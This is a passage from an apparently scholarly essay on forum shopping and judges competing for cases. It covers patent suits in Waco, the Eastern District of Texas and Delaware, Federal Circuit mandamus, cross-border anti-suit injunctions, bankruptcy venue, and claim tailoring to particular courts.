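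In December 2021, a month after Senator Tillis's complaint about Waco, Chief Justice John Roberts called for a review of how courts assign patent cases. In July 2022 Orlando Garcia, then the district's chief judge, ordered that new patent suits filed in Waco be randomly assigned among a dozen judges. Plaintiffs could still sue in Waco, but they were no longer nearly certain to get Albright.

Patent plaintiffs moved from the Western District of Texas to the Eastern District. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024) reports that suits in the Western District fell from more than 800 in 2022 to slightly more than 400 in the twelve months to mid-2024, while suits in the Eastern District rose from more than 400 to more than 900. Ricardo Bonilla, a lawyer who defends companies in both districts, said plaintiffs wanted certainty about their judge. They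 could still be almost sure of getting Judge Gilstrap in Marshall, but their chance of getting Judge Albright in Waco had fallen to one in thirteen.

The move took about a year to gather pace. Over the two years after the order, the Western District received 1,099 patent suits and Eastern Texas 1,455. Subtracting the second year's figures leaves roughly 700 first-year suits for the Western District and no more than about 550 for Eastern Texas. Part of the reason for the delay may be that patent owners with an earlier case before Albright had a better chance of getting him again. He continued to receive a disproportionate share of new suits in campaigns he was already handling, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026).

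That advantage lasted into 2024. LexisNexis' *High Volume Plaintiffs Turning Away from the Western District of Texas* (2024) found that Albright received 36 percent of the suits that high-volume plaintiffs filed in the district in the first half of the year. Purely random assignment among thirteen judges would have given him about 8 percent. In May 2024 the new chief judge, Alia Moses, required anyone who wanted to move a related case to Waco to give the assigned judge sufficient legal and factual reasons.

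Albright transferred to Austin in early 2025, and in April 2026 the Senate confirmed Chris Wolfe to the vacancy in Waco, according to IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026). That same month Albright announced that he would leave the bench at the end of August. He told Bloomberg Law that he missed being a trial lawyer (*Judge Albright, Texas Patent Magnet, Leaving Bench in August*, 2026). The Western District received 76 patent suits in the third quarter of 2026, down from an average of about 133 a quarter in 2025. The drop may mean that some plaintiffs had still been filing there in the hope of drawing him, but one quarter is not much evidence.

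### Delaware's disclosure order

Delaware lost filings because its chief judge, Colm Connolly, ordered parties in April 2022 to disclose outside investors who were financing their lawsuits in return for a share of any award. Delaware's share of patent suits fell from 22.2 percent in 2017–2020 to 11.1 percent in 2025, according to Unified Patents' summary of a study by Korok Ray and colleagues at Texas A&M University. The share in Eastern Texas, which has no such rule, rose to 29.1 percent.

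Unified Patents has an interest in this explanation, because it challenges patents on behalf of its member companies and campaigns for disclosure. The timing partly supports it. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a count in which Delaware and the two Texas districts together received nearly 60 percent of patent suits in 2021. Subtracting the Texas shares leaves Delaware with more than 20 percent that year, so the rise of Waco had not caused Delaware's decline. But the Waco order came only three months after Connolly's, and the return to Marshall may have drawn suits from Delaware for reasons unrelated to funding.

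If investors left Delaware to avoid disclosure, they seem to have kept financing suits elsewhere. The share of patent suits with identified outside funding rose from 20 percent in 2021–2024 to 25 percent in 2025. In that case, one court's disclosure rule changed where funded plaintiffs sued but did not make funded suits less common.

### Displacement and reduction

A reform can lower the favoured court's share of suits, the total number of suits, or neither. In 2025 plaintiffs filed 4,547 patent suits, the most in ten years, with 1,245 of them in Eastern Texas and 531 in Western Texas, according to The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). The main figures since 2007 are these:

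| Period | Suits nationwide | Eastern Texas | Western Texas | Delaware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2,775 | 13% | – | 6% | Klerman and Reilly |
| 2010, before the joinder ban | 2,769 | 10% | – | 9% | Klerman and Reilly |
| 2012, after the ban | 5,454 | 23% | – | 18% | Klerman and Reilly |
| 2014 | 5,077 | 28% | – | 19% | Klerman and Reilly |
| First half of 2015 | 3,141 | 44% | – | 8% | Klerman and Reilly |
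| First half of 2018, after *TC Heartland* | – | 12% | – | 20% | Managing IP |
| 2021, before the Waco order | over 4,000 | about 10% | almost 25% | over 20% | Gugliuzza and Anderson |
| 2025 | 4,547 | 27% | 12% | 11% | The Global Legal Post; Delaware from Unified Patents |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,166 | 34% | 7% | 13% | Unified Patents |

The rows come from different counts. Klerman and Reilly used data from Lex Machina, a legal data company, which is also the source of The Global Legal Post's figures. Lex Machina counted 4,547 suits in 2025, while its rival Docket Navigator counted 4,532. Unified Patents tries to exclude duplicates and suits that only changed venue, which may be why it puts Eastern Texas's share at 29 percent in 2025 rather than 27. Differences this small do not affect the comparisons below.

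*TC Heartland* reduced the concentration of patent suits, but much of that effect has since worn off. The leading district's share fell from 44 percent in early 2015 to 20 percent in 2018, then rose to almost 25 percent in 2021, 27 percent in 2025 and 34 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

A rule that shortens the plaintiff's list of courts should have roughly this effect. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a plaintiff who can choose the best of five districts keeps a little under half of the advantage she had with all 94. She keeps all of it if East Texas was her first choice and the defendant has an office there.

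The Waco order dispersed Waco's patent docket, but patent litigation remained concentrated. The leading district's share of suits was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2021. The two Texas districts together had about 35 percent of suits in 2021, 39 percent in 2025 and 41 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Texas as a whole accounted for 40.4 percent of patent litigation from 2023 through 2025 (Casady 2026, *Data Shows Texas Remains Center of Patent Litigation Universe*).

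It may have somewhat reduced the concentration of cases before a single judge. At his peak, Albright drew nearly 25 percent of all new patent suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). Gilstrap received 19 percent in 2025. The top judge's share therefore fell by about a quarter, even though the most popular district gained. That difference could disappear if Eastern Texas keeps growing.

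Total filings are harder to interpret. They fell after the 2022 orders, from more than 4,000 in 2021 to 3,120 in 2023 on Docket Navigator's count. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that they then recovered to 3,799 in 2024 and 4,532 in 2025. If the orders in Texas and Delaware discouraged some suits, the effect lasted only a couple of years. After *TC Heartland*, total filings stayed below their earlier peak for longer, but the decision cannot explain all of that decline because filings had already fallen from 6,115 in 2013 to 5,077 in 2014, three years before it.

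Plaintiffs may have lost part of their advantage even where suits only moved to another court, because a patent owner who leaves Waco for her second choice may expect a smaller settlement there.

### Who moves

Most of the movement in filings comes from non-practicing entities, companies that make most of their money by licensing or enforcing patents rather than selling products. In the third quarter of 2026, they filed 349 of their 650 suits in Eastern Texas, or 54 percent. Other plaintiffs filed 51 of their 516 suits there, or 10 percent. These numbers are provisional because Unified Patents had not yet classified 55 of the suits.

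Non-practicing entities and operating companies face the same venue statute, so the gap between them is evidence that plaintiffs' preferences matter as well as the law. Part of the gap reflects the type of case. Non-practicing entities file nearly nine-tenths of high-tech suits, and their defendants may be more likely to have offices in Texas. Operating companies also consider other things when choosing a court, such as customer relations and the risk of a countersuit.

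Three affiliated companies with patents on firearm triggers filed 99 suits that quarter, 51 of them in Eastern Texas, but these suits do not explain the district's recovery. Without this campaign, its share would have been 33 percent instead of 34.

### The harder route through the Patent Office

Changes at the Patent Office may also explain the recent figures. Since 2012 a company accused of infringement has been able to ask the office to cancel the patent through inter partes review, a proceeding before specialist judges that often costs less than a trial. In 2025 the office's leaders began refusing many more of these requests without considering their merits. The share of requests the office agreed to hear fell from 82 percent in January to 19 percent in August. A patent that is harder to cancel is worth more in court, which could have encouraged owners to sue.

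The change may also have unintentionally made Eastern Texas in particular more attractive to patent owners. The Patent Office was less willing to review a patent when a lawsuit over it was already well advanced, according to the patent litigator Patrick Muffo in Bloomberg Law's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026). A patent owner who sued in a fast court was therefore more likely to avoid review, and lawyers regard Eastern Texas as fast.

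But filings in East Texas had already more than doubled by mid-2024, before the Patent Office changed its practice, so the change did not start the return there. It may have contributed to the national increase in patent suits of almost a fifth in 2025, but it explains 2026 less well. In the first quarter, when reviews were still hard to get, suits fell by 21.6 percent from a year earlier. Muffo attributes most of the drop to a few companies that used to file large numbers of low-value suits, such as Cedar Lane Technologies, which filed 52 in 2025 but only 10 in the first months of 2026. Suits then rose in the third quarter, when the office was agreeing to hear 57 percent of requests for review.

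Many accused companies also responded to the change by asking for ex parte reexamination, in which a Patent Office examiner reconsiders the patent and the challenger takes no part after the request. In the first nine months of 2026, there were about 750 fewer requests for inter partes review than in the same period of 2025, and about 370 more for reexamination. Reexamination replaced about half of the lost challenges. The rest either were never made or became arguments in court, where challenging a patent is usually more expensive.

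Patent office review may remain harder to obtain. In October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Google's argument that the office has no authority to reject a request for review because of a patent's age, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Google's 'Settled Expectations' Case*.

### Correction by mandamus

Appeals generally have to wait for a final judgment, so a defendant who is denied a transfer usually has to go through the trial it wanted to avoid. The exception is mandamus, an order from a higher court to a trial judge while the case is still under way. To get it, the defendant has to show a clear abuse of discretion, which is much harder than persuading the appeals court that it would have decided differently. In patent cases from Texas, the defendant petitions the Federal Circuit, which applies the transfer law of the Fifth Circuit, the regional court of appeals.

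The Federal Circuit used this power repeatedly against Albright. On November 15, 2021, it ordered him to send three cases, against Apple, Atlassian and Google, to Northern California, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports. In the Google case, he had found California more convenient in other respects but kept the suit because he expected to reach trial sooner. The Federal Circuit ruled that statistics on time to trial could not by themselves weigh heavily against a transfer, according to IPWatchdog's *Google Wins Transfer as CAFC Continues Mandamus Spree Against Albright* (2021).

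In February 2023 the Federal Circuit went further in another Google case. It held that a quick trial matters less when the patent owner does not compete with the defendant in the market, as Shearman's *Federal Circuit Holds That Court Congestion Factor Has Less Significance* explains. A company that only licenses its patent can usually be compensated later with money, whereas a competitor may lose customers while it waits. The ruling weakened the main argument for keeping such cases in a fast court.

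In a related suit against Apple, Albright had also postponed his decision on the transfer until the parties finished gathering evidence, according to Schwabe's *In re*, a law firm's account of the 2023 Google ruling. Apple would have paid for much of the litigation in Texas even if it eventually won the transfer. The Federal Circuit told him to decide the transfer first. Otherwise, a plaintiff could have used the cost of waiting to get a settlement in a court where the case did not belong.

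The Federal Circuit sent similar orders to the federal court in eastern Texas. In May 2022 it directed that court to transfer three suits against Google, Waze and Samsung, as IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Continues Transfer Trend* (2022) reported. The trial court had given little weight to witnesses in Austin because they would have to travel for hours anyway. But petitions for such orders often fail. In *In Re Google LLC* (2024), the Federal Circuit let Albright keep Proxense's Waco suit over six patents.

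The latest transfer order came in October 2026, in a suit the University of Southern California had brought against Google in the Western District over Google Earth, Maps and Street View. Albright had refused to transfer the case, although he found that the convenience of willing witnesses slightly favoured California and that every other factor was neutral. The Federal Circuit found that the location of the evidence and local interest also favoured California, because Google had designed and developed the disputed features there. The university pointed to Google's product testing in Texas, but that testing was unrelated to those features. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Circuit Directs Transfer of USC Patent Suit Against Google* (2026), the panel called the refusal "a clear abuse of discretion".

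Google got its transfer more than eleven months after the suit began. Albright had already left the bench; Law360's *Fed. Circ. Overrules Albright, Sends Google IP Suit To Calif* calls him a former judge. The order is also nonprecedential, so it does not bind courts in later cases.

Mandamus seems to have deterred filings in Western Texas less than the 2022 assignment order did. The district received nearly a thousand patent suits in 2021, the year of the three November orders, and still more than 800 in 2022. A patent owner who files in her preferred court and loses a transfer fight ends up roughly where she would have been if she had filed in the other court, apart from the delay and legal fees, and she may obtain a settlement before the transfer. Filing in the preferred court is therefore still worthwhile as long as many cases stay there. The assignment order was more effective because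 it changed her chances in every new case, including those in which the defendant would never have asked for a transfer.

### From Texas to Munich and Guangdong

In 2025 a European ruling gave some patent owners a choice of country as well as district. BSH, a German appliance maker, had sued its Swedish competitor Electrolux in Sweden over patents from several countries, including Turkey. On February 25 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *BSH v. Electrolux* that the courts of a defendant's home country can decide whether the defendant infringed a patent from another EU state, even if the defendant disputes the patent's validity. Within the EU, the courts of the country that granted the patent still make the final decision on its validity. Lundstedt, who had earlier written an expert opinion for BSH, explains the ruling in *BSH Hausgeräte* (2025).

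The CJEU's ruling in *BSH Hausgerate v Electrolux* (2025) also covers patents from outside the EU. The defendant's home court can consider whether such a patent is invalid, but its finding affects only the two parties and leaves the patent in force. A German court could therefore decide a dispute over an American patent if the defendant was German.

In October 2025, Onesta, an American company that enforces patents, sued BMW in Munich over two US patents. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Anti-Suit Injunction* (2026), this was the first time an American party had asserted US patents in a foreign court. Bloomberg Law's *BMW’s Fight Over US Patents in Germany Previews Battles to Come* explains that American courts rarely order a company to stop selling a product when the patent owner makes nothing itself. Munich was attractive because a German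 court might be more willing to do so, and the threat of losing sales gives a patent owner far more bargaining power than a claim for royalties.

BMW responded by suing Onesta in Waco on December 15, 2025, and asking for an anti-suit injunction, an order that forbids a party to pursue a case in another court. The order does not bind the foreign court, but a company that disobeys it can face penalties in the country where it was issued. Albright granted the injunction orally on January 13, 2026, and gave his reasons in writing a month later.

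Fifth Circuit law allows an injunction against a foreign suit only if the two cases involve the same parties, the American case would settle the relevant issues in the foreign one, and the foreign case causes some recognized harm, such as frustrating an American policy. The judge must then weigh that harm against comity, the respect that courts owe to the courts of other countries. Albright found that the Munich suit undermined American control over American patents and deprived BMW of a jury and of extensive access to Onesta's evidence. He thought comity favoured the injunction because Germany and the United States had both joined a treaty that treats national patent systems as independent. He acknowledged that he knew of no earlier case in which such an injunction had ended a foreign suit filed before the American one.

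Onesta appealed, and the Federal Circuit temporarily paused the injunction. Before the appeal ended, Onesta dropped its German claims on the US patents, saying that a preliminary agreement with the chipmaker Qualcomm required it to. The Federal Circuit dismissed the appeal on April 20, 2026 (Davis, *Fed. Circ. Ends Anti-Suit Injunction Appeal In BMW Case*, 2026). BMW's lawyers called this a complete victory (Finnegan, *BMW AG Secures Complete Victory at Federal Circuit*, 2026). The dismissal left the injunction in force, but the appeals court never ruled on whether Albright was right to grant it.

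His decision nevertheless had influence, and Judge Xavier Rodriguez cited it in another Western District case in June 2026. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Antisuit Injunctions Have Not Gone Away* (2026) describes the case. Telebrands, which owns a US patent on an expandable garden hose, had persuaded Amazon to remove several Chinese companies' products. Some of those companies sued in Guangdong, arguing that they had not infringed the patent and that the removal was unfair competition. The Chinese court said it was clearly better suited than the American courts to hear the dispute, partly because calculating the damages would be more work than deciding the patent question. Telebrands then sued in Texas, where Rodriguez ordered the Chinese companies not to proceed with their Guangdong case.

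The legal scholar Hannah Buxbaum criticized Rodriguez for not considering comity, which Fifth Circuit law generally requires. She suggested he should at least have asked whether both cases could continue. If the Chinese court finished first, an American court could still refuse to recognize its judgment. This would protect Telebrands in the United States with less interference in China, but the company would have to pay for two cases.

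Forum shopping is harder to control across borders because the courts have no common superior. A chief judge in Texas can reassign Waco's patent suits, and the Federal Circuit can send a case to California, but nobody has similar authority over courts in Texas, Munich and Guangdong. Each court can only give orders to the parties, and those orders can conflict. A court in Jiangsu barred the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which was in a dispute with its Chinese subsidiary, from bringing intellectual property claims against the subsidiary anywhere in the world. In early November 2026, a Dutch court barred the subsidiary from enforcing that order in the EU.

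## Judges who compete for cases and what they offer

Forum shopping gives some judges a reason to change how they run their courts. A judge who wants more cases of a certain kind can adjust procedure to favour the party who decides where to file, usually the plaintiff. Plaintiffs notice and file more suits in her court. The judge gets what she wanted from the larger docket, so she has reason to keep the procedure as it is. This disadvantages defendants, who can't choose another court. Klerman and Reilly call this forum selling, but they don't mean the term as an accusation of corruption, since a judge may sincerely believe that each of her rulings is right.

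A few willing judges can decide a large share of the country's cases if plaintiffs have a wide choice of courts. When every plaintiff can file in any of the 94 districts, one district with a small advantage could in principle receive every suit. If each plaintiff could choose only among five districts picked at random, the favoured district would be available to about 5 percent of plaintiffs and could receive no more than that share of suits. Most areas of law limit plaintiffs to a few courts, which is why Klerman and Reilly think forum selling is fairly rare outside fields such as patents and bankruptcy.

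Advertising for cases does not by itself attract them. The federal court in western Pennsylvania adopted special rules for patent suits in 2005, and its chief judge later said the court wanted more such suits from out of state. But its cases moved slowly, and its judges did not favour patent owners in their procedures. Apart from one batch of related cases that other courts sent there in 2012, it received between 11 and 39 patent suits a year for a decade, with no upward trend.

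### What the Eastern District of Texas offered

Patent owners in the Eastern District of Texas could pick a judge by choosing the division in which they filed, and for years the court's rules made that choice more reliable for them than for other plaintiffs. Under a 2009 order, Judge John Ward received every patent case filed in Marshall and Texarkana, but only 90 percent of the other civil cases in Marshall and 10 percent of those in Texarkana. In 2011 the district joined a federal pilot programme for patent cases. Congress had specified that participating courts would initially assign these cases at random, but the Eastern District went on assigning them by division. This also made it easier for the judges to agree on district-wide rules that attracted more patent cases, because those who did not want such cases did not get them.

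Patent owners also had a better chance of reaching a jury. A judge can grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. In patent cases, this mostly helps defendants. They file 72 percent of the motions, and patent owners win only 29 percent of the summary judgments that courts grant, compared with more than 60 percent of trials. In patent cases, but not in others, judges in the Eastern District required anyone who wanted summary judgment to ask permission first in a five-page letter. Gilstrap had dropped the rule by late July 2016, according to a notice that Gugliuzza and Anderson cite.

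Between 2000 and mid-2015, judges in Eastern Texas granted summary judgment in 0.8 percent of the patent cases that ended there, compared with 3.7 percent in the rest of the country. Part of the gap arose because parties in Eastern Texas requested it less often. The district had 15.1 percent of patent suits but issued 9.6 percent of summary judgment orders. The letter rule may have discouraged requests. The judges also denied a larger share of the requests they received. In an earlier count that Klerman and Reilly cite, 26 percent of summary judgment motions succeeded in Eastern Texas, compared with 45 percent in Northern California.

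Patent owners won 72 percent of jury trials in Eastern Texas and 61 percent nationally, even though juries in Eastern Texas presumably heard some weak claims that judges elsewhere would have ended without a trial.

Suppose a defendant asks for summary judgment of invalidity and faces a jury if the judge refuses. Nationally, 31 percent of such motions succeeded, so the patent owner would survive the motion and win at trial 42 percent of the time (0.69 × 0.61). In Eastern Texas, where 18 percent succeeded, the owner would win 59 percent of the time (0.82 × 0.72). Roughly half of the 17-point difference comes from the judges and half from the juries. The cases in the two groups were not identical, so this is only a rough estimate of the court's own effect on the outcome. But a defendant would have to make a similar estimate before deciding what settlement to offer.

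Other practices made it expensive for defendants to keep fighting. Defendants, who hold most of the documents in a patent case, had to hand over every relevant one within a few months, without waiting for a request. By 2010 the average patent suit in the district had thirteen defendants, compared with fewer than four in Delaware or Northern California. The judges often made unrelated defendants share a single brief, and in joint trials they often gave all the defendants together only as much time as the one plaintiff. A company might therefore have to drop a good defence of its own to make room for arguments that applied to everyone. After Congress stopped patent owners from suing unrelated companies together, the judges combined the separate suits until trial, which preserved much of what patent owners had saved by filing a single suit.

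### Why appeals seldom reach these rulings

Refusing summary judgment carries very little risk of reversal by the Federal Circuit, unlike misstating patent law. The refusal does not end the case, so an immediate appeal generally needs the same judge's permission. If the case goes to trial, the appeals court reviews the trial, not the earlier refusal. Many appeals courts, including the Federal Circuit, also let a judge refuse summary judgment to a party who has met the legal standard for it.

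Appeals worked better when Congress made them available earlier in a case. In 2011 it created a Patent Office review for certain business-method patents and let defendants appeal immediately if a judge refused to pause the lawsuit during that review. Gilstrap refused to pause a case in 2014, and the Federal Circuit reversed him.

The results were less clear for transfers. Over several years starting in December 2008, the Federal Circuit used mandamus to order ten transfers out of Eastern Texas. The trial judges kept finding new reasons to refuse. In one case, the district court counted 75,000 pages of documents against a transfer because the patent owner's lawyers had scanned them and sent them to an office in Texas. In another, Ward gave weight to a patent owner's office in Longview, which it shared with another client of its lawyers. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments. Yet the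 share of patent cases that the district transferred fell from 9 percent in 2000–2008 to 5 percent between 2009 and mid-2015. Klerman and Reilly see signs of resistance in this, but they acknowledge that the orders may have lowered the share by deterring plaintiffs whose cases had no connection to the district.

Ward cited his low reversal rate as evidence that he was not biased. Some research supports him, finding that the Federal Circuit reversed Eastern Texas about as often as other districts. But a later count, covering 2009 to part of 2012, put the district's reversal rate at 55 percent, compared with an average of 38 percent in other busy patent districts. Even a low rate would be weak evidence of neutrality, because the rulings that most helped patent owners seldom reached appeal.

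### Expertise, speed and local juries

Companies accused of patent infringement seldom chose the Eastern District of Texas when they sued first to clear themselves. Its defenders attribute its popularity to expert judges, quick trials and predictable schedules, but those should have attracted accused companies too. From 2000 to mid-2015 the district received 15.1 percent of all patent cases but only 2.5 percent of these suits. Some of the companies could not have sued there, so Klerman and Reilly looked separately at 37 suits from 2012 and 2013 against patent owners based in the district. The companies filed only two of the 37 in Eastern Texas, about 5 percent, whereas patent owners filed 25 percent of their infringement suits there. Some of the companies may have preferred to sue at home, but then the district's speed and expertise mattered little to them.

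The timing does not fit these explanations either. When Eastern Texas began to attract patent suits, the courts in Los Angeles and Silicon Valley had much more experience with them. The typical wait for a patent trial in Eastern Texas grew from 1.8 years in 2000–2007 to 2.3 years in 2008–2015, while the district's share of suits increased. Summary judgment is usually quicker and more predictable than a jury trial, so a court that competed only on speed and predictability would use it more. But Eastern Texas and Delaware, the two most popular districts, used it least among the ten busiest.

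Juries account for more of the Eastern District of Texas's appeal, but not all of it. *Court Competition for Patent Cases* (Anderson, 2015) notes that patent owners won most often in the Northern District of Texas but preferred to sue in the Eastern District or Delaware. It also notes that the Eastern District received more than 1,300 patent suits a year, while the neighbouring Eastern District of Oklahoma received two in a decade.

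Ward's retirement on October 1, 2011 is a better test because it changed the judge but not the local population. From January 2010 until mid-September 2011, patent owners sued 96 percent of the district's patent defendants in Marshall or Tyler. Ward received most of the civil cases in Marshall, and Judge Leonard Davis received nearly all of the patent cases in Tyler. In the three months after Ward left, filings shifted overwhelmingly to Davis. They shifted again to Gilstrap after the Senate confirmed him and patent lawyers came to trust him. The ban on suing unrelated companies together took effect two weeks before Ward retired, but it applied equally in both towns, so it cannot easily explain a move between them.

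Klerman and Reilly conclude that friendly juries and forum selling reinforce each other. A judge who lets a case reach trial helps patent owners more when the local jury favours them.

### Why judges with fixed pay want more work

Patent cases are hard, and hearing more of them does not raise a judge's salary. Gugliuzza and Anderson identify seven possible reasons for wanting more of them. One is intellectual interest, often developed through earlier experience, and another is that the alternatives are duller. Ward said on a panel that "nothing would be worse" than trying only injury claims by railway workers. Patent cases also bring well-paid, skilled lawyers, whose work can save a judge some research.

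Judges may also want recognition. Patent judges receive invitations to conferences at resorts, and the Eastern District's own conferences have included dinner at the Dallas Cowboys' stadium and indoor skydiving with the judges. A heavy patent docket may also help a judge get promoted to an appeals court. Other judges have strong opinions about what the law should be. For example, Albright believed firmly in jury trials for patent disputes and almost always declined to decide early in a case whether an invention was the kind of thing that can be patented. He had nearly a quarter of the country's patent suits, so he could apply those opinions far beyond Waco.

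The other three reasons involve money or resources. Patent trials bring business to local lawyers, hotels and restaurants. One hotel in Marshall subscribed to the federal courts' docket system so it could call lawyers with upcoming trials and sell them rooms. Litigants also spend money in town for their own reasons. During a trial in Marshall, the video-recorder company TiVo paid $10,000 for the champion steer at a local festival, and two weeks later a jury awarded TiVo $74 million. A busy court can also get more staff and better facilities. Waco received an additional magistrate judge to help the district judge with patent cases. Albright also appointed technical advisers at the litigants' expense. One of them, his former law clerk, received $709,714 in the first half of 2021.

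Finally, judges can profit from their experience after they leave the bench. Three district judges left Eastern Texas for private practice in less than four years, a quarter of those who served there in that period. Only 4 percent of all federal judges who served between 1970 and 2009 left for private practice, even though that period was much longer.

These facts show what judges could gain, but not what motivated them. The evidence is strongest for intellectual interest, because Ward said he sought out patent cases for the challenge. Klerman and Reilly doubt that he or Davis foresaw the economic benefits in the early 2000s. Interest may therefore have started the competition, while local business and later careers may have helped sustain it. By then, a judge who turned patent owners away would have hurt neighbours and former colleagues.

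This may be why small towns keep such dockets longer than big cities do. The Eastern District of Virginia, which includes suburbs of Washington, attracted patent owners in the late 1990s with its quick trials. When the suits began to slow the court, its judges discouraged them by granting more transfers and assigning cases across the whole district.

### Cases that have nowhere else to go

This competition hurts other people as well as patent defendants. Someone facing a criminal charge in Waco, or suing the local police, usually cannot choose a less busy court. Klerman and Reilly found that the typical wait for trial in Eastern Texas's non-patent civil cases had grown by almost 40 percent since 2007, when the district became the most popular for patent cases.

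Gugliuzza and Anderson cite an empirical study of forum crowding, which measured what happens to other cases when patent suits fill a court. Some judges disposed of cases faster, and appeals courts reversed their decisions more often. Faster disposal can coexist with the longer wait for trial because very few cases reach trial. The higher reversal rate in non-patent cases can't be a side effect of a busier appeals court, because appeals in Texas patent suits go to the Federal Circuit and add no work for the regional court that hears the other appeals.

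The decline in quality appeared among judges who had shown a preference for patent cases. This suggests that the decline stems from how judges divide their attention as well as from the size of their workload. A judge who competes for patent suits may spend too little time on her other cases.

### Bankruptcy courts

Companies usually start their own bankruptcy cases, so judges who want these cases have to please the companies' executives, lawyers and lenders. The venue statute lets a company file where it is incorporated, where it has its principal place of business, or where an affiliate already has a case. A large company can therefore have a subsidiary file first in the court it prefers and then follow it there. Bankruptcy judges also have more reason than district judges to keep local lawyers happy, because they serve renewable fourteen-year terms and the committee that considers reappointment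 is likely to ask those lawyers about them.

Delaware's only bankruptcy judge received no large case in the 1980s. By the end of 1996 the court had 87 percent of the national market, according to the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whose work Klerman and Reilly summarize. Judges competed by approving high professional fees, allowing lawyers to be paid every 30 days instead of the standard 120, and leaving managers in charge of the companies they had led into bankruptcy. Delaware borrowed judges from other districts to handle the volume. If one of them proposed to transfer a case or reject a reorganization plan, the court quickly reassigned the case.

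LoPucki argues that creditors and the companies suffered. Of the companies that reorganized in Delaware between 1991 and 1996, 54 percent failed again within five years, compared with 31 percent in New York and 14 percent elsewhere. Kenneth Ayotte and David Skeel reply that companies likely to fail choose a cheaper and faster procedure, so Delaware's court may have attracted these companies without causing their failure. Robert Rasmussen excludes the cases in which the company and its creditors had agreed on a plan before filing. Among the rest, he finds no statistically significant difference between Delaware and other busy courts.

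LoPucki partly answers the selection argument by noting that when other courts copied Delaware's practices, their failure rates rose to about Delaware's level. But the companies that filed in those courts may also have become weaker, so the harm remains uncertain. The evidence of competition is much clearer, since bankruptcy lawyers and judges in several cities formed committees to win cases back. Lenders can limit the damage, because a company that needs money during its bankruptcy often has to let them influence where it files.

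More recently, judges have competed by approving what the scholar Adam Levitin calls "drive-thru" bankruptcies, in which the court confirms a plan within days or even hours of filing. Houston became a leading court for large bankruptcies. Its chief bankruptcy judge resigned in 2023 after the public learned that he lived with a lawyer who had represented the bankrupt companies in many of his cases. Gugliuzza and Anderson report that he had approved more than $1 million in fees for her work. A judge's conflict of interest affects many more companies when they have chosen the same court, although the conflict itself is not forum selling.

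### Forum selling in other courts and periods

Judges in Philadelphia's state courts competed for mass injury claims. In 2009 their president judge, Pamela Pryor Dembe, told a legal reporter that "we're taking business away from other courts" and that visiting lawyers helped the local economy. The court sometimes had juries decide how much a plaintiff had lost before they decided whether the defendant was responsible. Critics thought this favoured plaintiffs because jurors heard about the injuries first. In 2012 the court restricted this practice and the merging of separate claims, and filings soon fell by 70 percent. The drop suggests that plaintiffs had filed there in large part because of these procedures, although the court had also become slow by then.

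German patent judges seem to compete for cases "mostly by interpreting procedural rules in a pro-plaintiff way", according to research that Gugliuzza and Anderson quote. In the same research, a lawyer says judges want to attract litigation because they are only human and everyone wants to be famous.

Arbitration companies can also compete for cases. Anyone who registers an internet domain name must accept arbitration if a trademark owner objects to the name. The trademark owner alone chooses the arbitration company, which usually picks the arbitrator. Two companies soon dominated this market, and trademark owners won more often with them than with a third, eResolution, which closed its service in less than two years. One of the two leading companies issued eleven press releases in mid-2001, ten of which publicized victories for trademark owners.

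Early researchers also found that the leading companies gave more work to arbitrators who usually ruled for trademark owners. Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo later concluded from a statistical study that efficiency mattered more to a company's success than bias. Klerman and Reilly suspect that the study's monthly data could not show the effect of a reputation that builds up over years, but they acknowledge that nobody has reconciled the two sets of results.

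English judges had a more direct incentive to attract cases. Between 1600 and 1799, judges in the three common-law courts earned part of their income from litigants' fees, and plaintiffs could take most property, contract and injury claims to any of the three. King's Bench enforced more spoken contracts, allowed few defences and offered a quicker way to recover land. It grew from a minor court into the dominant one. Adam Smith thought such competition made justice swifter, and it probably did. But Parliament had to pass a statute to restrict the enforcement of spoken contracts, which suggests that judges had gone too far in favour of plaintiffs.

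### When both sides choose the court

Competition for commercial contracts has had better results, since companies that agree on a court in advance have reason to prefer a neutral one. New York created a commercial division with expert judges and efficient case management to try to persuade large companies to name its courts in their contracts.

A contract does not solve the problem if one side has no real say in its terms. Domain-name arbitration is also contractual, but everyone who registers a name has to accept the same terms, and the trademark owner still picks the arbitration company after the dispute begins. Klerman and Reilly are unsure whether arbitration clauses in consumer and employment contracts help. For bankruptcy, some scholars suggest that a company should name its court in its charter while it is still healthy. Lenders would then know the court in advance and could charge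 more if that court had a record of favouring managers.

Patent owners and the companies they accuse often have no contract in which they could have agreed on a court, so someone else has to limit the patent owner's choice. Anderson proposes requiring each district to assign patent cases to its judges at random. Klerman and Reilly expect this to do little in small courts whose judges mostly agree. Delaware has always assigned cases at random, but it has only four judgeships. Most of the judges in Eastern Texas seemed to support the policies that attracted patent owners, so choosing among them at random would have changed a plaintiff's prospects only slightly. Random assignment did more in Waco, where patent owners wanted one particular judge.

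Klerman and Reilly would instead let patent owners sue only where the defendant has its principal place of business or sells the most of the disputed product. They include the second option mainly because judges and jurors near a company's headquarters may favour a local employer.

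## Fitting the claim and the argument to the judge who will hear it

A plaintiff who has no say in who hears her case still decides which laws to sue under and what to argue, and she can tailor both to a particular court or judge. Much of this tailoring helps judges, because an argument that ignores what troubles the judge is of little use. It is hard to tell helpful tailoring from gaming, and to find out how often tailoring changes the result.

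### Dropping a claim to return to state court

The laws a plaintiff relies on help determine which court can hear her case. If she includes a federal claim in a state-court suit, the defendant can remove the whole case to federal court. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court decided what happens if she drops that claim after removal.

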